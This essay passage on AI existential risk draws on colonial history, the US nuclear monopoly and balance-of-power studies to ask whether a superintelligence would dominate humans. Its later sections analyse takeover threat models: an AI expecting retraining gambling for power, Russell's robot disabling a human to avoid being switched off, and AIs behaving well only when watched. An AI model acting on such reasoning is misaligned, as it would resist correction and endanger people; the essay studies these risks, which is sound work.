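British colonization nearly wiped out the Aboriginal people of Tasmania. Several thousand lived there when the British settled in 1803. By 1830 there were about 24,000 colonists, with about a million sheep on the best hunting grounds, and the colonists and Aboriginal people were at war. Officials moved most of the last 200 or so Aboriginal people to a settlement on Flinders Island, where disease killed the majority. Only 47 were left when the settlement closed in 1847. Others survived elsewhere, including women whom sealers had taken to islands in Bass Strait, and about 30,000 Tasmanians now identify as Aboriginal.

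The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had the same Polynesian ancestors as the Māori and had given up war centuries earlier. In 1835, about 900 Māori arrived with guns. The Moriori, who numbered around 1,700, met in council and decided to keep their law against killing and offer to share the islands. The Māori killed between 200 and 300 of them and enslaved the rest. In 1862 only 101 Moriori were alive. Because the two peoples had separated only a few centuries earlier, this is the clearest evidence that one people can kill and enslave another without being more intelligent.

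The Māori were in a strong position when Britain sought to annex New Zealand. They had many muskets and outnumbered Europeans there by about 40 to 1. In 1840 more than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In the English version they gave up sovereignty, but in the Māori version they gave up something closer to governorship and kept their chiefly authority. Within twenty years the settlers were as numerous as the Māori, and war and land confiscation followed. This is an example of the commitment problem, because Britain made its promise while the Māori were strong and the colonial government broke it once they no longer were. The Māori population fell to about 42,000 in 1896. It has since grown to around 900,000, and a tribunal that parliament set up in 1975 investigates breaches of the treaty, many of which have led to compensation.

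Stronger powers coerced Japan, but it had time to build up its own strength. In the 1850s, the United States used warships to force Japan to open its ports, and foreign powers imposed treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted their citizens from trial in its courts. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, a new government sent missions abroad, hired foreign experts, and built a conscript army and modern industry. Japan defeated Russia in 1905 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Its own experience of coercion did not stop it from annexing Korea in 1910.

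Ethiopia first kept its independence by defeating Italy in battle. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles and artillery from several European countries, including Italy. Italy then claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate under a treaty whose Italian and Amharic versions differed. At Adwa in 1896, Menelik's army of about 100,000 decisively defeated an Italian force of fewer than 18,000, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941.

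The British conquest of India, like the Spanish conquest of Mexico, relied on local soldiers. At Plassey in 1757 the East India Company had about 3,000 troops, two thirds of them Indian, and won largely because most of the opposing commanders had agreed in advance not to fight. The British never made up more than about one in a thousand of the people they ruled. Famines killed tens of millions under British rule, but the population grew. Indians staffed the army, the railways and most of the administration, and when enough of them refused to cooperate, Britain could not continue to govern and left in 1947.

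| Society | What the stronger side mainly wanted | Grade of coexistence at the worst point | Grade later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexica and Incas | Labour, tribute and precious metals | First, after enormous losses | Descendants share power as citizens, often unequally |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Land | Barely the first | A small minority's share of power |
| Moriori | Land and slaves | Barely the first | A small minority's share of power |
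| Māori | Land | First, with self-government in some districts | A minority's share of power, with reserved seats in parliament |
| Japan | Trade | Second, and part of the third | All three |
| Ethiopia | Territory and prestige | First, from 1936 to 1941 | All three |
| India | Taxes, trade and soldiers | First, with some self-government in the princely states | All three |

### What separated the outcomes

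The fate of the weaker side depended heavily on what the stronger side wanted. Sheep farmers in Tasmania needed grass and had little use for the people who hunted on it. The British in India could not maintain their rule without Indian taxpayers and soldiers. These cases fit the argument that a group is safer when it has something to offer than when it is merely in the way. But the Spaniards and the conquerors of the Moriori also wanted labour, and the populations they ruled collapsed. Usefulness gave the stronger side a reason not to exterminate people, but it did not guarantee that many would survive.

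Different time horizons help explain this. A Spaniard with a grant of native labour could work people to death, get rich and go home, while the Crown wanted taxpayers for generations. In 1542 the Crown issued the New Laws, which banned the enslavement of native people and restricted such grants. The missionary Bartolomé de las Casas had campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Settlers in Peru rebelled under Pizarro's brother Gonzalo and killed the viceroy, and the Crown withdrew some of the restrictions.

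People in the colonising countries often meant well but acted too late. In 1830 the British colonial secretary warned Tasmania's governor that wiping out the inhabitants would leave an indelible stain on Britain, but most of them were dead by the time the letter arrived. A public campaign forced King Leopold II of Belgium to give up his private colony in the Congo in 1908, after forced rubber collection had contributed to the deaths of perhaps millions. Such cases offer some support for Christiano's guess that a powerful civilisation will contain at least a little concern for the weak. They also show that this concern easily fails to protect the weak when the people dealing with them directly gain from ignoring it.

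Weaker societies did best where they had time to learn. The Mexica had two years between Cortés's landing and the final siege. The Japanese had known about European guns since 1543 and still needed about forty years of intense effort after 1853 to catch up. If we suppose that Japan started eighty years behind the leading powers and caught up in forty, it made 120 years of progress in that time, three times as much as the leaders made. At that pace, Japan would never have caught up with a leader improving three times as fast as nineteenth-century Europe. Japan could learn so quickly because its engineers were as intelligent as those they studied, an advantage that people facing a superintelligence would not have.

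Weaker societies could also exploit rivalries among stronger ones. Menelik could buy French and Russian weapons because both countries were happy to see Italy fail. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it still had to give up Laos to France and several Malay states to Britain. Mexico's peoples faced only one outside power, Spain, and after Tenochtitlan fell they had no other strong power left to turn to against it.

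## Whether dominant states have tolerated rivals

Siam and Ethiopia could play strong powers off against one another only because no single power had eliminated the others. In the late 1940s the United States had perhaps the best chance any modern state has had to eliminate its rivals. From July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, no other country had nuclear weapons. American generals expected the Soviet Union to build them within a few years, and some wanted to attack before it did.

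### The American nuclear monopoly

The U.S. nuclear arsenal was tiny at first, and few people even in the government knew its size. Published counts differ. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the nuclear monopoly, uses estimates that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed in 1994. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers.

| Year | Warheads in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* | Warheads in Gartner |
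|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The lower count is probably more accurate because it appeared a year after the government released its official figures for 1946 to 1961. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) dates that release to 1993.

Using America's atomic bombs would have been difficult. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Half of the simulated bombs would have landed more than three kilometres from their targets, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to be effective.

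The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions and could raise that to 320 within a month, while the United States had the equivalent of two in Germany. American officials estimated in 1948 that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes the Harmon Report, a 1949 study which predicted that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but not the population's will to fight, and might strengthen it. A member of Grace's reading group added that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

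The monopoly therefore fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could have killed many people, but it probably could not have taken control of the Soviet Union, let alone the world.

Some Americans still wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that an enemy commits an act of war as soon as it builds a force meant to destroy you, so striking first is self-defence. Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech in August 1950 that the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, who were outside the government, also supported preventive war at times, according to Dialogue Review's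 *Superintelligent takeover*. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Winston Churchill as another supporter.

TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out their reasoning that America's effective lead in atomic weapons would never be greater, because a few hundred Soviet bombs could destroy American industry however many more the United States had. This is the commitment problem as seen by the side losing its advantage.

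In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended changing the definition of aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the recommendation to President Truman and marked the relevant paragraphs for his attention. He never adopted it, and wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Anderson lost his post after recommending preventive war in a 1950 interview.

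Soviet caution also gave the Americans less reason to attack. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and gave only limited help to the Greek communists. Even when he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, he made few preparations for a wider war, and he gave up once American and British aircraft had supplied the city. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes some of this restraint to fear of the bomb, but concedes that there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking during the blockade. Whatever its motive, the caution gave the Soviet Union time to build its own weapons. A superintelligence with a similarly cautious rival would know that the rival might be waiting until it was better armed.

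### The Baruch Plan

The United States did try to use an international agreement to prevent a rival from arising. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international agency control all dangerous nuclear activity, with power to inspect every country. The United States would eventually give up its bombs. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their veto over nuclear matters, so that no country caught building a bomb could block its own punishment.

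In Bostrom's terms, such an agency would have been something like a singleton for nuclear weapons, created by consent. Dialogue Review attributes the plan's failure to Stalin's realisation that America's friends could easily outvote him. The order of the steps was another obstacle. The Americans meant to keep their bombs until the inspections were working, which would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while its strongest opponent was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, but then the Americans would have disarmed without knowing whether Stalin was secretly building a bomb, which he was. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

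It is unclear whether Stalin would have accepted any terms, but the episode shows why even a leading state's sincere offer to share power can fail. The weaker side has to make itself permanently weaker before it finds out whether the offer is sincere.

### Why human powers hold back, and whether an AI would

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses America's early nuclear monopoly to ask why human powers leave such advantages unused. He suggests that they get diminishing returns from having more, dislike risk, doubt that they would succeed, fear division in their own ranks, and object to the human and moral costs. He thinks these considerations would be less likely to restrain an AI.

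Diminishing returns and dislike of risk are closely related. Few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. Suppose a state controls a share *s* of the world and can attack to gain all of it, but will be left with nothing if it fails. If it values its holdings in proportion to their size, it should attack when its chance of winning is above *s*. If their value rises only with the square root of their size, its chance has to be above

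√*s*

A state of the first kind that already controls half the world needs a 50% chance of success, while a state of the second kind needs about 71%. In 1945 the United States was by far the richest country and had a great deal to lose.

An AI might have very little. If it controls a hundredth of the world, an AI with the square-root preference needs only a 10% chance of taking everything to justify the gamble, and one that expects its developer to retrain it may think it has nothing to lose. Bostrom plausibly argues that an AI may not have diminishing returns, but even an AI that did have them could gamble if it started with little. Diminishing returns would best deter an AI that already had secure property or influence.

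Bostrom also considers an AI that needs only a fixed amount of something. It won't gamble to get more, but it may still fight to protect what it has. If it thinks leaving a rival alone has a 5% chance of ruining everything and attacking has a 2% chance, it will attack.

Doubt about success was probably the strongest restraint in the 1940s, and it was well founded. A superintelligence might have doubts too, since it could not rehearse a war against every government on Earth. But a decisive advantage removes such doubt, so the restraint of a state with a few dozen inaccurate bombs tells us little about how a power that is almost certain to win would act.

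Internal division worked differently in America from the way Bostrom describes. His conspirators worry that a smaller group among them will take over next. If 60% of a population can strip the other 40% of power, a majority within the 60% can then do the same to the rest. There is little evidence that this fear restrained Truman. Instead, the people who wanted a war could not start one, because Truman kept the weapons out of military hands in peacetime and an air force chief could dismiss Anderson. If all of an AI's copies shared one goal, there would be no dissenting copy to stop the others from starting a war. But copies might come to differ as they learned separate things, and an early superintelligence would still depend on people who could refuse to cooperate.

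The United States had real moral objections to starting a war, but it was prepared to use atomic bombs if one broke out. It had just destroyed two Japanese cities, and its war plans assumed atomic attacks on Soviet cities. Truman said he prayed that he would never have to use the bomb again, but that he would if necessary. Gentile mentions the ideal that America should never throw the first punch, along with uncertainty over what sort of threat would justify an attack.

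Bostrom asks what would have happened if a state could have disarmed everyone else at the flick of a switch, without hurting anyone. Many decent people might have favoured that, and a humane AI could reason similarly. Moral objections to killing would then stop it from killing a rival's people but not from disarming them. An AI could instead follow a rule against seizing power, whatever the benefits, as many people follow rules about lying. Its developers would have to teach it that rule, and they can't yet be sure which rules their systems have learned.

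The monopoly counts against the claim that a leading power will always strike while it can. It is much weaker evidence of how a leader with a truly decisive advantage would act, because the Americans had good practical reasons to hold back.

### How often one power has come to dominate

Political scientists used to think that a state trying to dominate the others would almost always fail. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of this view, argued that when one state grows too strong, the others copy its methods and form alliances against it. That is roughly what happened in Europe, where Habsburg, French and German bids for supremacy all failed.

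But Waltz based his law on Europe. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested it on other places. Their eight case studies run from Assyria in the ninth century BCE to East Asia in 1900 and include Greece, Rome, India, ancient China and the Americas. They count a system as balanced if it has two or more leading powers. In their cases, one power became supreme "over and over again".

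The editors then compared these cases with a larger dataset. According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), it covers more than forty state systems and a total of 7,500 years, and balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. (The total presumably counts overlapping systems separately, since states have existed for only a little over 5,000 years.) Most systems moved towards dominance by one power, which sometimes lasted for centuries, but Europe was the exception. The political scientist Daniel Nexon, who reviewed the book with three others, concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that the evidence refuted the stronger versions of Waltz's theory.

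Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why weaker states fail to stop a rising one. Each would rather let the others do the fighting. Some fear a neighbour more than a distant rising state, and others join the rising state for a share of the spoils. Suppose a state would lose 100 if defeated and 20 by joining an alliance. It should join only if there is at least a 20% chance that its own contribution will decide the war. In a large alliance, each potential member may reasonably put the chance lower, in which case none joins and all are defeated.

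The ancient Chinese state of Qin exploited this. In the third century BCE it was one of seven large states that had been fighting and allying with one another for generations. Qin had reformed its army and administration, and it used bribes and separate deals to keep its opponents apart. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered all six, one after another. Qi, the furthest away, stood by while Qin took the other five, and then surrendered.

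Qin eliminated its rivals as states but kept most of their people as taxpayers, soldiers and labourers. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, the new emperor collected weapons from all over the country, melted them down into bells and statues, and moved 120,000 rich families to his capital. This was close to the disarmament a superintelligence might impose, although Qin's wars had already killed enormous numbers of people. Rebels still overthrew the dynasty within about fifteen years, and a new dynasty soon reunited most of the country. Rival states divided China again for most of the period from 220 to 589 CE, so Oxford University Press goes too far in claiming that the Chinese system of many states never reappeared.

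The count of balanced and unbalanced systems is evidence against the assumption that several superintelligences would automatically keep one another in check. It is less useful for predicting what the winner would do, because it doesn't distinguish leaders that tolerated rivals from leaders that could not reach them. Kaufman and colleagues class a system as dominated even if some powers remain outside the dominant state's control, so Rome qualifies despite the neighbouring Parthian Empire. "Unbalanced" also includes systems where one state was merely much stronger than the rest. Zweibelson (2023) points out in *The Singleton Paradox* that no dominant state has lasted forever or ruled all of humanity.

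### Rising powers and ruling powers

In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The peaceful cases were Spain overtaking Portugal in the late fifteenth century, America overtaking Britain in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

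Allison's list may overcount wars, because people are more likely to notice and remember rivalries that led to war. If he missed 14 peaceful cases, the share that ended in war would be 40% instead of 75%. The cases also overlap, since the Habsburgs, France, Britain and Germany each appear several times. Critics dispute some of the cases as well, for example by questioning whether the challenger was really rising or the defender was really dominant.

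A superintelligence that suppressed a rival would be in the position of the ruling power, so predicting its behaviour also depends on who started the wars. In at least three of Allison's 12 wars, the rising power struck first. Japan attacked China in 1894 and Russia in 1904 (Allison treats these as one case), Germany invaded Poland in 1939, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941. In 1870, however, it was the ruling power, France, that declared war on Prussia. The 12 wars show that shifts in power are dangerous, but not that the ruling power usually attacks.

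Britain's response to the United States is the best example of a dominant state accepting a rival's rise. In the 1890s it gave in to American demands over a border dispute with Venezuela, and it later reduced its fleet in the Caribbean. War would have been very expensive, Germany was a closer threat, and many British politicians thought a world led by Americans would suit them well enough. Similarly, an AI might accept being overtaken by another AI whose goals were close to its own, though it would first have to find out what those goals were.

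### Neighbours who were no threat

Dominant states have often left weak neighbours alone. From the late fourteenth century, the kings of Korea sent several embassies a year to China's Ming emperors. The envoys brought tribute and performed the kowtow, a ritual bow to the ground. The emperor sent gifts in return and formally approved each new king. Korea ran its own government, taxes and army. When Japan invaded in 1592, the Ming sent troops to help repel the invasion. Koreans had self-government, the second grade of coexistence, but no say in Chinese policy.

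According to an Oxford University Press publication, Chinese rulers mostly knew where to stop expanding, and gifts and ceremonies made their supremacy easier for others to accept. They learned some of this from failure. The Ming annexed Vietnam in 1407, faced twenty years of resistance, withdrew, and went back to accepting tribute. Vietnam could not threaten China, but it could make occupation more trouble than it was worth. A superintelligence that could govern people with hardly any effort would not have this reason to withdraw.

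China's next dynasty, the Qing, had a real rival in the Dzungars, a Mongol people who had fought it for decades for control of Central Asia. In the 1750s, after a defeated Dzungar leader rebelled, the Qianlong emperor ordered his army to destroy them. The nineteenth-century historian Wei Yuan estimated that soldiers killed about 30% of the Dzungars and that smallpox killed another 40%. Korea was still sending tribute to the same court at the time. The contrast supports treating rivals and weaker minds as separate problems, but it also suggests that a rival's people may not survive its defeat. Qin had found conquered people useful, whereas the Qianlong emperor apparently decided that the Dzungars would be a danger as long as they existed.

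### Sabotage as deterrence

States might refuse to let anyone reach a decisive advantage in AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They consider sabotage relatively easy and think MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position.

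The motive would be fear of what the winner could do. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes the prediction that a country with superintelligence to itself might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". (The comparison is a little unfortunate, since Cortés needed a huge army of local allies.)

States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and around 2010 a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel wrecked Iranian centrifuges. But Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the countries that attacked them. In 1963 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and asked the Soviet Union for its view. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb the next year. States have been much more careful about sabotaging countries that can retaliate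 forcefully, as all the leading AI powers can.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country can wait until it has suffered a nuclear attack to retaliate, and its threat to do so prevents the attack. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its superintelligence, when outsiders may not know how close the project is. A state that acts too early may start a war over an ordinary data centre, but if it waits too long, the AI may be able to defend itself.

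In *The Manhattan Trap*, published a few months earlier, Katzke and Futerman (2024) drew a gloomier conclusion from the same incentives. They agree that a state would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, but they take this as a reason to expect a great-power war, and therefore not to race. A nuclear-armed state might risk a limited strike on data centres that then escalates into a wider war. They think a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves.

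Katzke and Futerman call the situation a *trust dilemma*. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state. Racing alone is worth 3, because the winner might lose control of its AI or see a few people use it to seize power at home. Racing against a rival is worth 1, and being left behind is worth 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is the better choice when

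4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to be above one half.

MAIM could make restraint easier. If sabotage reduced the value of racing alone from 3 to 1, racing would be worth 1 whatever the rival did, and restraint would be better whenever *p* was above a quarter. But if false alarms led states to attack innocent projects, cutting the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 2, *p* would again have to be above one half. The threat of sabotage therefore helps only if states can tell who is racing.

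Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful in 2026, when companies that sell ordinary AI services openly aim to build superintelligence, perhaps in the same data centres. The results would also be easier to steal than a bomb programme's. A country that leaves a shared nuclear programme has to build reactors and obtain fissile material, but as another member of Grace's reading group noted, one that leaves a shared AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives. It would still need enough computers to run the stolen AI, so inspectors would probably do better to look for large data centres, which are hard to hide.

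## Whether evidence about humans carries over to AI

In all these precedents the stronger side was human. A superintelligence would not eat, breed or grow old, so using the precedents to predict its behaviour is arguing by analogy. Analogies range from worthless to excellent as evidence, and philosophers have found fairly good ways to judge them.

### What makes an analogy good evidence

An argument by analogy compares a known case, the *source*, with a new case, the *target*. Because the two are alike in certain ways, a further feature of the source probably belongs to the target too. In Russell's gorilla problem, the source is the relation between gorillas and humans, the target is the relation between humans and a superintelligence, and the further feature is that the gorillas have lost control over their future.

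An argument from humans to AI can rest on many resemblances and still be weak, if those resemblances have little bearing on its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid was right about the resemblances, but most of them have little to do with whether a planet can support life.

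An argument from analogy can become weaker as the two cases become more alike. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some hope of finding life on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but cold makes life harder, so Mars is more likely to have had life then. Similarly, an AI that shared the human fondness for pets would be more like humans, but that fondness would probably make it less dangerous.

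The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an analogy supports a conclusion only if the features the two cases share are part of what caused the outcome in the source, and the target is not known to lack anything essential to that cause. Paul Bartha later turned this into two tests. The source must show a clear link between the shared features and the outcome, and there must be no *critical disanalogy*, meaning a difference that would break the link in the target. One critical disanalogy is enough to defeat an argument, but other differences may not matter, however many there are. For example, the fact that an AI runs on silicon matters only if being made of flesh and blood was part of what made humans dangerous.

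Both tests require judgment. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal rule for analogies exists. People have to examine the facts of each case and decide how much they want to prove. The logician Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument "suggestive" because he claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal rods would attract both. He knew of no cause that connected the two, but he had good reason to try the experiment, and it worked.

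The gorilla problem easily meets the standard for a reason to take the danger seriously. It would have to meet a much higher standard to serve as a forecast, and nobody can safely test it by experiment.

### The causes, one by one

To assess an analogy, the economist John Maynard Keynes sorted the features of the source into those the target shares, those it lacks, and those it may or may not share. The table sorts five causes of past harm to weaker parties in the same way. The results depend on whether the superintelligence still relies on human workers.

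| Cause of harm | Example | AI that needs people | AI that runs its own industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for the same resources | Neanderthals | Absent | Present if its goals are large |
| Fear of future rivals | The Dzungars | Present | Present while people could build another AI |
| Wanting land more than labour | Tasmania | Absent | Present if its goals are large |
| Inability to bargain | Wild animals | Absent | Unknown |
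| Absence of care | Most cases, to some degree | Unknown | Unknown |

An early superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep the workers as well as the power plants and chip factories. Once machines did the work, an AI with large ambitions would be in the same position as the sheep farmers in Tasmania, who wanted the land but didn't need the labor of the Aboriginal people living on it.

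Fear of rivals carries over best, because it comes from having long-term goals and does not depend on biology at all.

Bargaining is harder to classify. People can talk to an AI, unlike mammoths facing human hunters, and they would have plenty to offer while it needed them. Later, their only leverage might be their ability to do damage, as in Barnett's settlement, and nobody knows how long that would last.

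The deadliest historical case, the Americas after 1492, largely fails Bartha's second test because epidemics caused most of the deaths, and computers don't carry germs. The nearest equivalent would be a by-product of the AI's industry, such as waste heat. But a superintelligence would understand its by-products far better than the Spaniards understood smallpox, so harm from them would seldom be accidental, and people's safety would depend on whether the superintelligence cared enough to prevent it.

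### Whether dominance needs a drive

Some sceptics think the most important cause of human domination was a desire to dominate, which an AI might lack. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker describes the argument from history and rejects it. According to this argument, humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, so a very intelligent AI would do the same to humans. Pinker replies that this confuses intelligence with motivation, because intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal and does not supply the goal. Human intelligence evolved through natural selection, which is a competition, so in humans it comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources. An AI that had never been through that competition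 could be brilliant without wanting to do either. If Pinker is right, this is a critical difference between humans and AI, and it weakens the argument from history.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the same case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination any more "than horns do". Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans mostly live alone. The males of both species fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

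This is decent evidence about status within a species, but much weaker evidence about what one species does to another. Most of the harm humans have done to animals, as with the Amazon rancher and the monkeys, involved no wish to dominate them. The drive to dominate seems important in the conquests, where men like Cortés risked their lives for rank and gold. So if Pinker is right, the conquests are a poor guide to how AI would behave, but the extinctions humans have caused are still a reason for concern.

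Russell gave the standard reply to LeCun and Zador in 2019, in an exchange recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button however small *p* is. Its only goal is to deliver the coffee, and it has no hatred, built-in survival instinct or desire for power.

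LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. He said the robot would have no reason to stay switched on once it had delivered the coffee. If it misbehaved, engineers could add new terms to its objective, and he argued that a second machine designed only to stop it would win any fight. Zador accepted that disabling the human was technically a solution, in the way that 642 and −638 are technically a solution to X + Y = 4. But he argued that killing people invites retaliation, and that a robot strong enough to ignore retaliation could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that an AI nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

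A simple extension of Russell's example shows what a safeguard would have to do. Suppose the robot loses *c* points for pressing the button, and its task is worth *V*. It now presses only if

*p* × *V* > *c*

With a penalty of 5 for disabling someone, an AI will never do so to fetch a coffee worth 1. But if its task is worth 1,000, it will disable someone as soon as the chance of being switched off exceeds half a per cent. A penalty that makes a coffee-fetching AI safe may therefore not restrain one with a more important task. A flat ban on disabling people would hold however much the task was worth, but the AI would have to apply it to every way of disabling someone, including ways its developers had never thought of.

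LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since clever people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, concluded that everything depended on whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving it, but that Russell would not.

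Russell's argument assumes a robot that takes every opportunity to raise its reward even slightly, but real systems might be less consistent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines AIs that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they never try to take over the world for Walmart's sake, because they haven't learned to behave that way. She thinks buyers may prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules. Instrumental convergence therefore requires an AI that pursues its goal thoroughly enough to try unusual and drastic methods, even if it has no urge to dominate.

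### Whether AI is free of natural selection

The claim that AI never evolved may also stop being true. Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies is already subjecting AIs to natural selection, because AIs vary, new versions inherit much from old ones, and unsuccessful lines disappear. He expects this selection to favour selfish and deceptive systems.

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares AIs to dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and get rid of the ones that bite. Developers and customers likewise decide which AIs survive, and they want friendly ones. In his view, selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind, with nobody choosing. Boudry agrees that superintelligent AIs competing in a truly Darwinian environment could become quite dangerous, but he sees no sign that anyone is heading for one.

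The comparison with dog breeding is reassuring only if developers can detect misbehaviour, because they can't select against what nobody notices. An AI that behaves well whenever people are watching would pass. Boudry also points out that airlines have become much safer despite fierce competition, because passengers insist on safety. But passengers risk their own lives in a crash, while a company that buys a slightly dangerous AI gets the whole benefit of using it and bears only a tiny part of a risk to everyone, so it has much less reason to insist on safety.

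### Whether smarter species eliminate others

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues dispute the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones. They know of no species other than humans that has done this, but they cite a case of the reverse. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species died out, and many of them were surely more intelligent than plants.

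By their account, one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. They argue that AI today does none of these. Before a superintelligence could decide that humans were superfluous, machines would have to take over an enormous amount of work:

- mining, global shipping and the trade in precious metals
- building and maintaining power stations
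- making chips and building data centres
- laying internet cables
- all the logistics that connect these

Robots are improving much more slowly than software, and people could intervene at every major step. Until the last of those steps, AI would need humans as much as humans need the plants that make oxygen. Richards and colleagues therefore consider mutual benefit far more likely than competition. They add that an AI could kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but that governments would first have to build such weapons and hand them over.

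The list is useful, and most of it still held in late 2026. But a checkpoint helps only if people are willing to stop there, and each item on the list would also be profitable to automate. The comparison with plants is also less comforting than it sounds, because humans can't live without plants, yet they have cleared about a third of the world's forests and kept the plants they find useful.

Early plants in the Devonian wiped out other species as a by-product of growing, without any intelligence or hostility. This disproves the idea that the cleverest species always wins, but it gives no reason to doubt that one species can displace another.

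The list also covers only extinction. An AI could take control of the future long before it could do without miners, just as Britain ruled India while Indians did nearly all the work. Pinker argues that a superintelligence without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". That is probably true of an early one, but it might soon gain the cooperation it needed, as Cortés did in Mexico.

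### Intelligence or accumulated culture

Another objection is that individual intelligence was never the source of human power. The best-known version is in the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which credits human success to knowledge that people learn from one another and build up over generations. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. His advantage comes from what millions of people discovered before him, and from living among people who can coordinate by phone and bank transfer.

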